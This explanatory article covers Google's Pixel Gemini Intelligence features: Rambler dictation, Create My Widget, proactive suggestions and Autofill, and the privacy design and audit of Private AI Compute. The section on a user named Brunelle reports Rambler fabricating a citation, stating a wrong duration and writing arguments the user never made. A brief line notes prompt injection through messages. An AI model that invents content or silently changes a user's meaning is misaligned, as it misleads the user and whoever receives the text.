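Gboard's early dictation software had three components, according to PhoneArena's *Google updates Gboard keyboard on Pixel phones with offline speech recognition*. Roughly, one matched short slices of audio to speech sounds, one assembled the sounds into words, and one chose the most likely sequence of words. The third component lets dictation software write "two tickets" instead of "too tickets", which sounds the same. In 2019, Google replaced the three components with a single model that did all three jobs and could run on a Pixel without a connection.

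Both designs aim for a faithful transcript, but faithfully transcribed speech is often poor writing. People restart sentences, repeat themselves and correct details they just got wrong. Listeners barely notice, because pauses and tone of voice mark what to ignore. A transcript loses most of those signals, so a reader who gets the message "3 p.m. um 2 p.m." has to work out when the meeting is.

### What Rambler adds

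Google presented Rambler in May with a correction like that one, according to NeuronFeed. The first row below illustrates this kind of correction. The second comes from Google's developer guide to Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, the speech model behind Rambler, and the third is modelled on another example in that guide. Rambler's wording may differ.

| Word-for-word transcript | Cleaned-up text |
|---|---|
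| let's meet tomorrow at 3 p.m. um 2 p.m. | Let's meet tomorrow at 2 p.m. |
| we should uh invite Alice and wait no Bob and Carol | We should invite Bob and Carol. |
| first book the room second order lunch third email everyone the agenda | 1. Book the room 2. Order lunch 3. Email everyone the agenda |

A short list of words to delete would be almost enough to remove "um". The correction is harder to handle because the speaker never says that 3 p.m. was wrong. In "Doors open at 3 p.m., um, 2 p.m. for members", both times are right, and a rule that deleted whatever came before the "um" would remove the general opening time. The model has to use the rest of the sentence to determine whether the second time replaces the first.

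Even Google's example involves a guess about what the speaker meant. The cleaned-up version drops Alice from the invitation, which is probably what the speaker wanted. But the speaker may have been about to say "Alice and Dan" and changed only the second name, in which case Alice should still be invited.

Rambler also condenses what the user says. Zack promised text that makes the user's point "cleanly and concisely", and Li found in *Pixel 11’s Gboard Rambler is prompt-based, rather than real-time* that it filters out run-on sentences as well as fillers. The user can then tap the microphone again to ask for changes, such as a different style, a longer text or emoji.

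Pixel phones already had some spoken editing commands before Rambler. An older version of Google's help page *Use advanced voice typing features* lists "Undo" and "Clear all", as well as "Make my message clearer" on the Pixel 9. Rambler doesn't require users to learn set phrases.

Google's example of a message in two languages mixes English and Hindi. Older dictation software usually handles one language at a time, so it can transcribe a Hindi word in an English sentence as the closest-sounding English word. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe detects the language automatically and can follow a switch mid-sentence. In its developer guide, Google still recommends specifying the language in advance where possible because this improves accuracy.

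It is hard to find out which languages Rambler supports. The model handles more than 85, but Google's *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* says Rambler is available only in "select countries and languages" and doesn't list them. The feature has a Japanese name in Gboard, "AI 音声入力" (AI voice input), and *Pixel 11「AI 音声入力」利便性向上へ【アプリ解析】* (石井, 2026) uses it for the Pixel 11 version. The name suggests that Rambler supports Japanese, though a translated menu doesn't prove it.

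### Speak first, read afterwards

On a Pixel 11, the microphone button in Gboard has a small Gemini star when Rambler is on. The user taps the button and talks while a waveform fills the strip above the keys. No words appear until the user taps a checkmark, which ends the session and inserts the finished text. Li compared this to sending a prompt to the Gemini app.

Rambler users don't see the text appear as they talk, which most people would not expect after the May announcement. Android Authority's *Gboard is learning to turn your stream-of-consciousness rambling into polished text* (2026) reported that Rambler transcribes and cleans up speech "in real time". This could mean that the model starts work while users are talking, so that the text is ready soon after they stop, or that Google processes the audio immediately and doesn't keep it for later.

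Waiting until the recording ends avoids showing text that keeps changing. A correction at the end of a message can change a word at the beginning, so Gboard would have to keep revising live text, for example from 3 p.m. to 2 p.m. But Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* describes a streaming version of the model that returns results bit by bit, so Gboard could show a rough transcript during the recording and replace it at the end.

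In mid-November, Rambler's text still appeared only after the user tapped "Done", according to *Missing Gboard’s Rambler on your Pixel 10?* (Siddiqui, 2026), a guide for Pixel 10 owners.

### What leaves the phone

Siddiqui also wrote that Rambler uses "on-device AI", which is incomplete at best. Android Authority's *Gboard Rambler has a usage limit* (2026) reports that, according to Google's support page, the polished transcriptions depend on the cloud, and models on the phone take over when the connection is poor or missing. At the May briefing, Ben Greenwood, a director in Google's Android team, also described a combination of cloud and on-device processing.

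The offline mode handles only basic punctuation, capital letters and some cleanup. It can't rewrite speech in another style or handle complicated spoken edits. Android Authority considered it effectively the same as the offline voice typing on earlier Pixels and presumed that it leaves filler words in, though Google's mention of "cleanup" makes that presumption less certain.

Two other pieces of evidence fit this division. Some Pixel 10 owners had to update AICore, which runs Gemini Nano, before Rambler appeared, which suggests that the phone does at least part of the work. On the other hand, Pathak (2026), in *How to add the Pixel 11's Rambler feature to your Android phone*, reported that an unofficial app called PixelBoard makes Rambler work on any Android phone. That would be surprising if the main model had to run on Google's newest chip. (A keyboard can read everything its user types,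 so installing an unofficial one takes a good deal of trust in its developer.)

Google says it uses the audio only for transcription and never stores it, but the audio could still leave the phone. Android Authority reported in May that Rambler first turns speech into text and then polishes the text. If the first step ran on the phone, only text would have to go to Google. But Google's later post describes Gemini 3.5 Transcribe as turning raw audio "directly" into polished text. If that model runs in a data centre, which seems more likely, the recording has to go there.

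The promise also doesn't cover the text. With the older voice typing, some spoken edits sent Google the command and everything in the text field, but no audio. Google said it stored none of this data. Rambler can also edit existing text, and if it works the same way, adding one spoken sentence to a long private note could send the whole note to Google's servers.

### Limits and dictionaries

On 13 August, the day after the Pixel 11 launch, Android Authority's *Gboard's Rambler could learn your slang as you speak along* (2026) pointed out a line on Google's support page that made Rambler "subject to usage limits". It wasn't clear what would happen to someone who reached them until five days later, when a Google representative confirmed that Rambler switches to offline mode. Users can still dictate after that, but a heavy user could lose the rewriting partway through the day. Google didn't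 specify the limits in either statement.

The dictionary is more confusing because there are two. Gboard already had a personal dictionary, and on the Pixel 11 Li found a setting that lets Rambler use "relevant terms" from it. The setting helps with names and jargon, which speech models often transcribe incorrectly. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe accepts up to 1,000 special terms from developers but works best with 100 or fewer, which may be why Gboard passes on only the relevant ones.

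The second is the Rambler Dictionary, for "words learned from Rambler voice typing". Android Authority found it in August on a screen in a test version of Gboard. Aestumanda, a user's blog, describes it as part of Rambler, but on 5 November Rao (2026) reported in *Gboard beta hints at a smarter Rambler that learns your words* that Rambler still couldn't save corrections or learn a user's vocabulary. The screen may have been added before the feature worked. Rao also found other unreleased settings for remembering corrected words, recognising names in the user's contacts, and importing or exporting a list of corrections. Until Google releases these, someone whose surname Rambler misspells may have to correct it every time or add it to the personal dictionary by hand.

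### How well it works

Droid Life (2026) called Rambler a top-tier feature and found in September that other Pixel 11 owners agreed. When Rambler came to the Pixel 10, Kellen (2026) wrote in *Pixel 10 Got the Pixel 11's Best Feature This Week* that the site's staff were using voice typing more than ever. He thought people might dictate longer messages than before because the transcription was so good.

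Rambler worked less well for longer pieces. In the Tom's Guide article *I wrote and edited this article with Pixel 11's 'Rambler' dictation feature*, a writer who tried to dictate and edit the whole piece found the automatic formatting a big help. But when editing a large block of text already in the document, Rambler sometimes succeeded and sometimes "mess[ed] the whole thing up". Without a preview, the writer had to remember what they had just said while planning the next sentence and deciding what to change.

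The available measurements are for the model, not for Rambler. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put the model's word error rate at 4.0% for the streaming version and 2.6% for the version that handles recorded audio. At 2.6%, a 150-word message, or about a minute of speech, would contain about four errors. On FLEURS, a multilingual benchmark, the rates were 5.50% and 5.04%, respectively, across a set of widely used languages. Google also reports that the final text arrives 70% faster than with its previous model, Chirp 3, which matters for Rambler because the user has nothing to read until then.

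Word error rate mostly measures how accurately software recognizes spoken words. Testers calculate it by counting the words that the software got wrong, left out or added, and dividing by the number of words in a reference transcript. If the transcript is the nine words "let's meet tomorrow at 3 p.m. um 2 p.m.", the correct rewrite, with the meeting at 2 p.m., leaves out three words, so its error rate is 33%. A rewrite that wrongly kept 3 p.m. would also leave out three words and have the same error rate.

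Testers could instead use the ideal rewrite as the reference. The correct version would then score 0%, and the wrong one, with one wrong word in six, would score 17%. But a version with "meat" instead of "meet" would also score 17%, even though no one would miss the meeting because of it. A useful test of Rambler would have to check whether the rewrite kept the times, names and intentions, which none of these figures measure.

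### When the rewrite changes the meaning

*Gboard's Rambler Rewrites Your Intent*, a blog post by a user named Brunelle, describes the clearest failures. Brunelle dictates rough notes to clean up later, and one ended with the reminder "Provide citations." Rambler turned this into a polite request, "Please provide citations for this information." On a second attempt, it produced a made-up citation, "(Smith, 2023)".

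Another note was a reminder to calculate how long Brunelle had been using GrapheneOS, a version of Android. Rambler wrote that it had been about two years, but it had been 14 months. A third note was a reminder to expand on the lack of a live preview, and Rambler wrote an argument about it that Brunelle had never made.

In all these cases, Rambler treated something the user wanted written down as an instruction. This is a side effect of letting people edit in ordinary language. If "make this sound more professional" is a command, "provide citations" can look like one too. The older system's fixed commands were less convenient but easier to avoid saying by accident.

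Brunelle worries more about small changes than about invented citations, which are easy to spot. The way Rambler cleans up speech gives good reason to expect some small changes. Google's developer guide lists "like" as a filler, but in "there were, like, twenty people", it shows that twenty is an estimate, and deleting it makes the number sound exact. Repetition can also carry meaning, as in "I'm really, really sorry", which is warmer than "I'm really sorry". Removing the hedges from "I think I can probably come" would make it sound like a promise.

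Ordinary dictation also makes plenty of mistakes, but many are obvious, such as "let's meat tomorrow". A rewrite usually reads well even when it is wrong, and the user has no transcript to compare it with. The recipient is even less likely to notice an error.

It is hard to tell how common this is. Brunelle chose the worst examples, spoke through a headset in the wind, and didn't say how many notes came out right. The enthusiastic reviews don't settle it either, because someone who didn't notice a changed meaning wouldn't complain about it.

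Rereading the text before sending is probably enough for a casual message to a friend. Numbers, names and words like "not" deserve the most attention. The "Standard" mode is better for quotations, or for notes where the exact wording matters. Brunelle accepts that the rewriting is valuable for people communicating across a language barrier, for whom a clear sentence may be worth a slight change to what they said.

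### Wispr Flow, Typeless and other rivals

Rambler entered the market after Wispr Flow and Typeless, two start-ups' dictation apps that already turned rambling speech into tidy text. *My favorite Gboard upgrade looks ready to launch, and I can't wait* (Bhatia, 2026) described Rambler as Google's answer to Wispr Flow. Pathak counted dozens of such dictation apps, priced from free to $10 a month.

Rambler's main advantage over Wispr Flow and Typeless is convenience. It is part of Gboard, a keyboard that many Android users already have, and works wherever they can type with it. The other two also run on computers and don't require a recent flagship phone, so they suit someone who dictates at a desk or owns an older device. Google has also put the model behind Rambler into the Gemini app for Macs and plans to add it to Chrome.

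All of these products rewrite speech, so any of them can make a mistake that reads smoothly. Comparing their accuracy would require running the same recordings through each app and counting changes of meaning as well as misheard words.

Google's own AI Edge Eloquent differs more in privacy, because it cleans up dictation with models that run on the device. Google released it in April, a month before announcing Rambler, but only for iPhones. It was also a separate app, which made it less convenient than a feature built into the keyboard.

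In September, Microsoft's rival keyboard, SwiftKey, began testing a similar voice mode, which gives Android users who want to keep their speech on the phone another option. It works completely offline and on any Android phone, according to Android Authority's *SwiftKey’s answer to Gboard’s Rambler mode has one big privacy advantage* (2026). Samsung may also add such a mode to its keyboard with One UI 9.5, according to a leak Siddiqui mentions.

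## Create My Widget

A widget is a home screen panel that shows information, such as the weather forecast, without the user opening an app. Normally a developer makes it as part of an app and decides in advance what it shows, how it looks and what happens when someone taps it. The user can choose from the developer's options, but a cyclist who cares only about wind speed and rain may still have to look past the temperature and a cloud icon.

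Apps such as KWGT already let Android users design widgets themselves, but TechRadar pointed out that these apps rely on predefined kinds of data, such as the weather. With Create My Widget, the user describes the widget in ordinary language, and Gemini designs it and finds the information.

### From a description to a widget

On a Pixel 11, the cyclist would long-press an empty part of the home screen, then tap "Widgets" and "Create". The app suggests ideas in categories such as weather alerts, which included wind forecasts and tide times when 9to5Google listed them in May. The cyclist could start from one of these or type "Show me only the wind speed and rain for my area".

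Gemini may ask a follow-up question, such as which town to use. The widget then takes a minute or two to build while the screen shows a progress percentage, according to Sood (2026) in *Google's Create My Widget can transform your Pixel home screen*. But Snyder (2026), in *I built these 5 widgets with Create My Widget*, had several working widgets to choose from in about half a minute.

In Google's own demonstration, the prompt "Show me my monthly shopping spend" also produced a carousel of widgets in Material, Android's standard visual style (Siddiqui, 2026, *Google rolls out Create My Widget to Pixel 10 and 11 series*). The cyclist could swipe to the design that shows wind speed in the largest text and tap "Add". According to *How To Create Custom Widgets For Your Pixel* (Bonnett, 2026), the preview is live, so the cyclist should be able to spot an obviously wrong number before adding the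 widget.

If the cyclist later wants to add wind gusts, they can long-press the widget, tap "Edit" and enter a new description, which Gemini applies to the existing widget.

### What RemoteCompose does

In its May post for developers, Google called the RemoteCompose framework "the engine behind Create My Widget". The home screen is an app, and Android keeps apps apart for security, so a weather app can't draw directly on the home screen. It has to send a description of the widget, which the home screen draws.

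RemoteCompose is a new way of writing such descriptions. It produces a binary document that describes an interface and some light interaction, and that one app or machine can pass to another (CommonsWare, *RemoteCompose*, 2025). Roard's *Introducing RemoteCompose* (2025) calls this "more than a display list, less than an application". A display list is a series of drawing instructions, such as "draw a white line from here to there". A RemoteCompose document can also contain arithmetic, layouts, animations and responses to touch. Roard gives the example of documents small enough to store on contactless cards with room for about 700 bytes.

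The arithmetic lets some widgets stay current without a new document being sent for each update. In Roard's clock example, the document contains a rule that turns the minute hand 6 degrees every minute, and the software that displays the document supplies the time. A countdown to Christmas could work in much the same way.

The built-in values that Roard lists are the time and data from the device's sensors. A phone has no wind sensor, so something has to fetch each new wind speed reading and pass it to the widget. Google hasn't explained how Create My Widget does this, or whether Gemini has to process each update.

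It is also unclear how much of the widget Gemini creates. RemoteCompose provides the building blocks, including boxes, rows, columns, text and drawing operations. Gemini could assemble them freely, perhaps putting the wind speed in large type above a smaller figure for rain, or it could fill in templates prepared by Google's designers. The suggested categories and the shared Material style would be consistent with templates. However, Snyder got Gemini to add team news to a widget of basketball scores, so users aren't confined to one topic per widget.

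Either way, Gemini doesn't have to write and install a new app. If the widget is only a RemoteCompose document, a badly made one shouldn't be able to do much more harm than showing the cyclist the wrong wind speed.

The framework also handles resizing. Google's *Widgets just got better on Android 12* described how the company's own widgets adapted to their size, with more functions in the larger versions. Developers could plan and test those versions in advance, but nobody has tested the cyclist's widget. RemoteCompose has layouts for this, such as "FitBox" and "CollapsibleRow". Judging by their names, they choose an arrangement that fits or leave out some items when space is short. If the cyclist shrinks the widget, the rain figure might move below the wind speed or disappear.

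RemoteCompose's new widget features work on Android 16 and later. Gemini Intelligence requires 12 GB of memory, which the Pixel 10a lacks, but displaying a small document seems unlikely to need that much.

### A first step in "generative UI"

Brooks described Create My Widget as "the first step in generative UI". A user interface (UI) is the part of a program that people see and touch, and a generative UI is one that software makes in response to a request. When someone asks a chatbot about the wind, the model writes an answer, but the chat window stays the same. In Create My Widget, the model also shapes the panel that displays the answer.

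Widgets were a sensible place to start, though Google didn't explain the choice in detail. They are small and mostly display information, and Android already has a place for them. A user who dislikes a generated widget can remove it. A generated banking app would need many connected screens, and a mistake in one could cost the user money.

A week later, Google promised in *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) that Search would build dashboards, trackers and "mini apps" for long projects such as planning a wedding or moving house, with subscribers getting them first. This sounds like the next step after Create My Widget.

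Create My Widget was a first step only for Google. The phone maker Nothing already had AI-made widgets, which Gadget Hacks called "a genuine first". Nothing's widgets run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, with restricted access to calendar, location and contacts. Gadget Hacks thought Google's version could combine more kinds of data because it is part of Android and uses Gemini.

The cyclist's widget gets new numbers, but its design apparently stays the same until the cyclist edits it, so the interface is also less fluid than the term "generative UI" might suggest. According to NeuronFeed, Ben Greenwood of Google compared the feature to asking a personal assistant a question and "having them just bring you the answer on repeat".

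### What information it can use

Create My Widget can draw on Google Search, Gmail and Calendar, according to Newsroom America. During setup, the user chooses either web and location data only or results personalised with information from Google's apps and Gemini. Web and location data should be enough for a widget that shows wind and rain, but one that lists upcoming flights from Gmail needs the personalised option.

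Some of Google's more ambitious examples, such as a trip dashboard or a monthly spending tracker, rely on personal data. The user can change the connections later in the Create My Widget app. If a widget needs data from the phone or another app, the user also has to tap "Allow". It is unclear from that wording which other companies' apps, if any, can supply data.

### Where it works

Create My Widget is available in the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and India. It works only in English, and users must be at least 18. *Google reveals who can use Pixel’s Create My Widget* (Keverenge, 2026) cites Google's support page for these limits.

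Create My Widget doesn't link to Gemini's Connected Apps in the UK. Users there should still be able to make a widget that shows wind and rain, but probably not one that finds train bookings in Gmail. Task automation arrived in the UK in November, so the restriction doesn't cover all of Gemini Intelligence. Canada and Australia have Create My Widget but not task automation, while Japan and Korea have task automation but not Create My Widget.

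The feature came out first on Googlebook laptops. In September, Li (2026) had reported in *Android's Create My Widget 'app' detailed on phones, Googlebooks* that it would reach the laptops in early October. Google began releasing it for the Pixel 10 and Pixel 11 series on 10 November. Some owners had to wait, but they could get it sooner by joining a beta programme in the Play Store, even if their phones lacked the November update. Siddiqui's list of supported phones contains only Pixels. Google had also promised the feature for the Pixel Watch 4 and 5 but had not yet released it.

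Bonnett reports that some requests may use more of a person's Gemini allowance and that certain widgets may need a paid subscription. Keverenge notes that Google doesn't specify which features this affects or what the limits are. It would be useful to know whether only a widget's initial design counts towards the allowance, or every update as well.

### What testers built

Snyder tested Create My Widget most extensively, using it for more than a month on Acer and Dell Googlebooks and then on a Pixel 11. The five widgets were a score tracker, a countdown, a flight tracker, a stock tracker and a habit tracker.

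The score tracker shows the feature at its best. Snyder follows the men's basketball team of St. John's University in New York and hadn't found an Android app with a widget for a particular college and its conference. A short prompt produced a widget showing the team's three latest results, and tapping a result opened Google's sports page for the team. Few developers would think it worthwhile to make a widget for such a small audience, but Gemini can make one on request.

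The countdown to Christmas worked too, and Gemini gave it a festive background. But when Snyder asked for a picture from Google Photos instead, Create My Widget replied that custom photos "cannot be used as background images". Snyder didn't expect people who already use widget design apps to switch without this option.

The flight tracker found booking confirmations in Gmail. Snyder had no trips coming up, so it showed only the most recent one. Tapping the flight opened the confirmation email, which was useful for finding a booking number, but Snyder would have preferred the Google Flights page. Snyder wrote that the widget doesn't replace a specialised app such as FlightAware or Flighty. A confirmation email normally dates from the day of booking, so a widget that relies on it won't show later delays or gate changes.

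Sood tried the cooking idea from Google's announcement by asking for a weekly planner of different high-protein recipes, and called Create My Widget "easily my favorite" of the November features. Sood and Snyder both used the beta on their phones and wrote for Android Authority, so their enthusiasm is early evidence from one publication.

### How current and accurate is it?

A widget is meant to save people from opening an app, so they need to be able to trust that its information is current. In Snyder's tests, the prompt for the basketball widget included "Update daily", and both that widget and the flight tracker had a manual refresh button.

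Daily updates are fine for following a team that plays a couple of times a week, except during a game. They would be of little use to the cyclist, since a calm morning can turn into a windy afternoon. The cyclist could ask for hourly updates, but Snyder's example doesn't show whether Create My Widget would follow that schedule. If the cyclist had to press a refresh button before each ride, the widget would lose much of its advantage over a weather app.

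There is even less evidence about accuracy. Snyder found that the score widget worked and mentioned no wrong results, but didn't describe checking its scores against another source over several weeks. Google advises users to check the widgets' responses, which is easy for a basketball score and harder for some of Google's other examples.

Siddiqui describes spending tracker designs showing a total for November but not how Gemini calculated it. If the total comes from receipts in Gmail, it will leave out cash purchases and purchases from shops that don't email receipts, and it could count a refunded order as spending. Users couldn't detect these errors from the total alone, so a bank statement would be a useful check before using it for a budget.

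## Autofill, proactive suggestions and where personal data is processed

Two Gemini Intelligence features depend on personal data even more than a spending widget that needs receipts from Gmail. Autofill with Google is meant to find details such as a passport number and enter them in forms. Proactive Assistance offers information before the user asks for it. Google has built special protections for the data used for proactive suggestions, but task automation follows the Gemini app's ordinary rules, which by default let human reviewers see screenshots.

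### Personal Intelligence

Users who have connected Gmail to Gemini can ask when their flight leaves, and Gemini will look for the booking. This doesn't require Personal Intelligence. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, eligible users who opt in to that feature let Google use data from certain connected apps to personalise what Gemini does for them. Gemini might then consider where they have stayed before when suggesting hotels.

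Disconnecting Gmail from Gemini doesn't delete Gmail information that Gemini has already saved in the user's activity history. If the user deletes an email in Gmail, Gemini may keep using the email's contents for several days.

In May, heise online reported that Google didn't offer Personal Intelligence in the EU, so people there may have to wait longer for features that depend on it.

### Autofill and the passport number

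The new Autofill doesn't appear to be available anywhere yet. In November, Google still listed it as "coming soon", without naming any countries. If Chrome fills in more form fields than it used to, the reason may be a different change. Google had already announced an expansion of Chrome's autofill in November 2025, according to heise online.

When the feature arrives, someone filling in a visa application could tap the passport number box and let Autofill offer the number from a connected app. They would first have to opt in to Personal Intelligence and then turn on its link to Autofill, which Google calls "strictly opt-in". They could turn the link off later.

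Google hasn't explained how Autofill will choose between several possible answers. A parent's Gmail account might contain the whole family's passport numbers, along with one from an expired passport. Few people know their passport number by heart, so they may not notice a wrong suggestion unless they check it against the passport.

Google's protections also end when the user submits the form. Whoever runs the website then has the number, and if the site is a scam, they can misuse it no matter how carefully Google handled it beforehand.

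### A flight card that nobody asked for

When a friend messages a Pixel 11 user about an upcoming trip, a card can appear in the conversation with the user's flight details and whether the flight is on time, according to Engadget's *Google's Pixel 11 phones offer more proactive AI notifications and help* (2026). Sood adds that the card can include a flight-tracking link that the user can share with the friend.

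The card combines private and public information. The phone has to interpret the message and find the right booking in the user's data, and something then has to look up the flight's current status. That makes the card more useful than Snyder's flight widget, which relied on a confirmation email.

Google plans similar suggestions for other situations. If the conversation is about dinner, the phone may offer to reserve a table. It may also suggest a membership number in a hotel or airline app. A preview feature uses the phone's location, so someone waiting for a table at a new restaurant might get a lock screen notification about the menu and the seats with the best view. Google told buyers they might need a subscription "for higher usage", which suggests that cloud models handle some of the processing.

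Consent works differently for proactive suggestions than for Autofill. Google says that users decide whether to share their data "by action, like when you tap a suggestion from Magic Cue", the old name for Proactive Assistance. But the phone has to read the message and find the flight before it can show a suggestion, so the tap only controls what the friend or another app receives. The user can stop the phone from reading the message only by turning the feature off in settings, and the friend who sent it can't stop this at all. Google calls the Autofill link "strictly opt-in" but doesn't say the same of proactive suggestions, so they may be on by default.

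Engadget and Sood both described what Google announced at the launch, and neither reported how often the cards appear or how often they are right. A useful test would count both relevant messages that produced no card and cards with the wrong information. A missing card matters little, because the user can still look up the flight. A wrong card could be a nuisance. If it showed the outward flight when the friend was asking about the return, and the user shared it without checking, the friend might go to the airport on the wrong day.

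### Two protections on the phone

For proactive features, Google says it uses "technologies like Private Compute Core, Private AI Compute, or protected KVM". This wording doesn't specify which of them handles a particular card.

Private Compute Core is a part of Android that keeps sensitive data, such as what is on the screen, apart from other apps. Features inside it have no direct connection to the internet and have to fetch or send data through a separate service, whose code Google publishes. This makes it harder for a feature to send sensitive data somewhere without anyone noticing.

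The user still has to trust Android to maintain the separation. An attacker who controls the core of the operating system could bypass it.

Protected KVM, the technology behind Android's protected virtual machines, is designed for that case. A small program called a hypervisor runs underneath Android and keeps Android out of the virtual machine's memory. The user would still have to trust the hypervisor, the chip and the software inside the virtual machine. The finished card also has to appear on an ordinary Android screen, where the attacker could presumably read it.

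### Private AI Compute

Neither protection helps once data leaves the phone, which is where Private AI Compute comes in. heise online compared it to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which Apple had announced in June 2024. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief, and the outside audit describe the process in detail. If the flight card used it, the steps would be roughly these:

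1. The phone proves to one Google server that it is a genuine device and gets an anonymous token in return. The server signs the token without being able to see it, much as someone might sign a sealed envelope through carbon paper, so Google can't later match the token to the phone.
2. The phone connects through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, two internet infrastructure companies. The relay knows the phone's internet address but can't read the request. Google's servers process the request but don't get the address.
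3. The phone checks that the server at the other end can use a secret key, which Google's systems make available only to servers running approved software. It then sends the message and booking details in encrypted form.
4. A Gemini model on Google's own AI chips works out the answer. Another server checks it against Google's policies and for copyrighted material.
5. The answer goes back to the phone, and the servers discard the data when the session ends.

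The servers that handle the request have memory that is encrypted or otherwise closed off, and Google's administrators cannot log in to them. Pixel owners can see in their phone's network logs when it has used Private AI Compute, but the logs don't show what happened on the server.

In the 2025 design, the check in step 3 is indirect. The phone relies on a central Google system called Borg Prime to inspect the server and vouch for it, rather than inspecting the server's software itself.

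A check like this also has to be recent. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a weakness the firm found in a comparable system at Meta. An attacker who broke into a sealed server once could have kept its proof of identity and used it indefinitely on a fake server, which WhatsApp users' phones would have trusted. Meta addressed the problem. Google's internal authorisations expire, which should make such reuse harder.

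Sealed servers protect data from people who want to look at it, but they don't stop a model from following a malicious instruction hidden in a friend's message. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, needs separate defences.

### What the auditors found

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review Private AI Compute before announcing it. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review between April and September 2025, according to NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025). The full report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* by Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), lists 11 findings. The auditors rated three as medium risk, four as low, four as informational and none as high or critical.

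Two of the medium findings could let an attacker overload a server or app, which threatened the service's availability more than users' privacy. The third concerned the timing of the messages that establish a connection at the start of each request. A Google insider who could see when those messages arrived might match them to a request that reached the model a moment later. This would be easy if only one person were using the system, but Google replied that so many people use it at once that their requests are hard to tell apart. Anderson and colleagues agreed that it would be difficult, but called timing the most prominent remaining risk to users' privacy, because a single insider could in principle attempt the attack and would be unlikely to get caught.

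People with unusual habits have less protection. Someone who regularly uploads very long documents might stand out, because encryption hides a request's content but not its length. The auditors also noted that a request's timing can reveal that an email or call has just arrived.

Their main conclusion was that users would have strong protection against a rogue employee, and they knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out. But they wrote that outsiders could get the data if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". The company could, for instance, have Borg Prime approve a modified server that sent copies of everything elsewhere. The relay would then be the only protection. It makes it hard to pick out one person's requests, but a request about a flight may well contain the passenger's name.

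This is weaker than Google's claim that the data is accessible to no one else, "not even Google". The difference comes mostly from how chips work, not from a flaw in the design. A chip needs the data in readable form to run a model on it, because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for a large AI model. Whoever designs the chip could therefore build in a way to copy the data. Google can realistically claim only that no individual at the company can read the data, and that the company has made it hard to change that secretly.

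In 2025, outsiders mostly couldn't check Google's system for themselves. Google published digital fingerprints of the programs on its servers, which can confirm that a program matches one on the list but don't show what it does. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google, and auditors it gave access to, could verify whether anyone had tampered with the system. The auditors sometimes had to rely on Google too. To check that a crash wouldn't save users' data, they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed the programs.

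The audit also didn't cover two things that matter for the flight card: the AMD-based platform that some of the sealed servers run on, and the phone apps that use Private AI Compute. It therefore can't show whether Proactive Assistance sends only the message and the booking or much more.

### A memory that lasts

Discarding data after each session is one of the system's best protections, because an attacker who breaks in can't read requests from earlier sessions. Google plans to give up some of this protection. In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a lasting memory that would let an assistant continue on a laptop from where it stopped on a phone.

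*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Google would encrypt this memory with keys held only on the user's devices. When a model needs the memory, a sealed server would briefly decrypt it, answer the request and encrypt it again. A stolen copy of the stored memory should therefore be useless. But a break-in at a sealed server could expose more than it could now, since the server would have access to some of the user's past as well as the current request.

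Google also published a tamper-proof record of its server software, and Pogorelec reports that phones will be able to verify the software before sending data. That would answer part of the 2025 criticism. Google commissioned another audit. Trail of Bits' *Google Longfellow* (2025), a web page about an earlier project, lists a September 2026 audit of the new memory among the firm's related work. Google presented the memory as a technical capability, and it isn't yet part of any product.

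### What Google keeps from task automation

The user might now ask Gemini to book an Uber to the airport for the same flight. In its May post, Google doesn't promise to use Private AI Compute for this request. The rules for screen automation are in the Gemini privacy notice.

The screenshots Gemini works from can include anything visible in the app. A setting called Keep Activity determines what Google may do with them. It is on by default for adults with personal accounts, according to the anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026). Task automation is only for adults, so nearly everyone who tries it on a personal account will start with the setting on.

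| | Keep Activity on | Keep Activity off |
|---|---|---|
| How long Google keeps the data | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours under the October rules; about two months under the new ones |
| Use in training AI models | Yes | No, unless the user sends feedback |
| Review by people | To improve Google's services, and for safety | For safety, or if the user sends feedback |
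| How long Google keeps reviewed data | Up to three years | Up to three years |

The periods in the table are Google's general rules for what people share with Gemini, though Rambler's audio has its own terms. The notice has no separate period for screenshots from automation, so the general ones presumably apply. Google says reviewers see only "a subset of chats", so most screenshots probably never reach a person.

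Deleting a task from the activity history doesn't delete a copy that a reviewer has already seen. Google disconnects the data from the user's account before passing it to outside reviewers, but pictures are more likely than most other data to identify the user anyway. A screenshot of an Uber booking, for example, may show the passenger's name and pickup address. Google is more careful with location data in the same history, replacing a precise position with an area of more than three square kilometres that contains at least 1,000 users.

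Details of a flight may therefore be processed on sealed servers when they appear on a card, but show up in a screenshot that a reviewer can read when the user asks Gemini to book a ride to catch it. This difference makes some sense because the user asked for the ride, whereas proactive features read messages that nobody gave them. Google may also need examples of failed orders to improve the feature. But people who have heard about Private AI Compute could easily assume that it covers everything called Gemini Intelligence.

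### Turning it off

Under the October rules, users keep screenshots out of training and routine review by turning off Keep Activity in the My Activity section of their account. This also disconnects Gemini from Gmail and the rest of Google Workspace, so it could no longer look up the flight, and users lose their chat history.

*Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 17 November that chat history and training, now controlled by a single switch, would become separate settings worldwide over the following weeks. Users will be able to keep their history and still refuse to have it used for training. Screenshots from task automation will presumably follow the training setting, though the October notice was written for the single switch. It is also unclear whether Gmail will stay connected for someone who turns off only training.

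Both new settings are off by default for people who had already turned off Keep Activity, according to *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин* (Сизов, 2026). For everyone else, history stays on, and they can make a separate choice about training. Users may want to check that setting once it appears.

Under the same update, Google will store chats for about two months when history is off, roughly 20 times as long as before. The longer period also applies to temporary chats, which Google doesn't use for training. Сизов notes that OpenAI keeps temporary chats for up to 30 days and that Anthropic keeps the equivalent for 30 days by default. Google said it needs the chats to respond to users, process feedback and protect its services, but didn't answer when asked what prompted the change.

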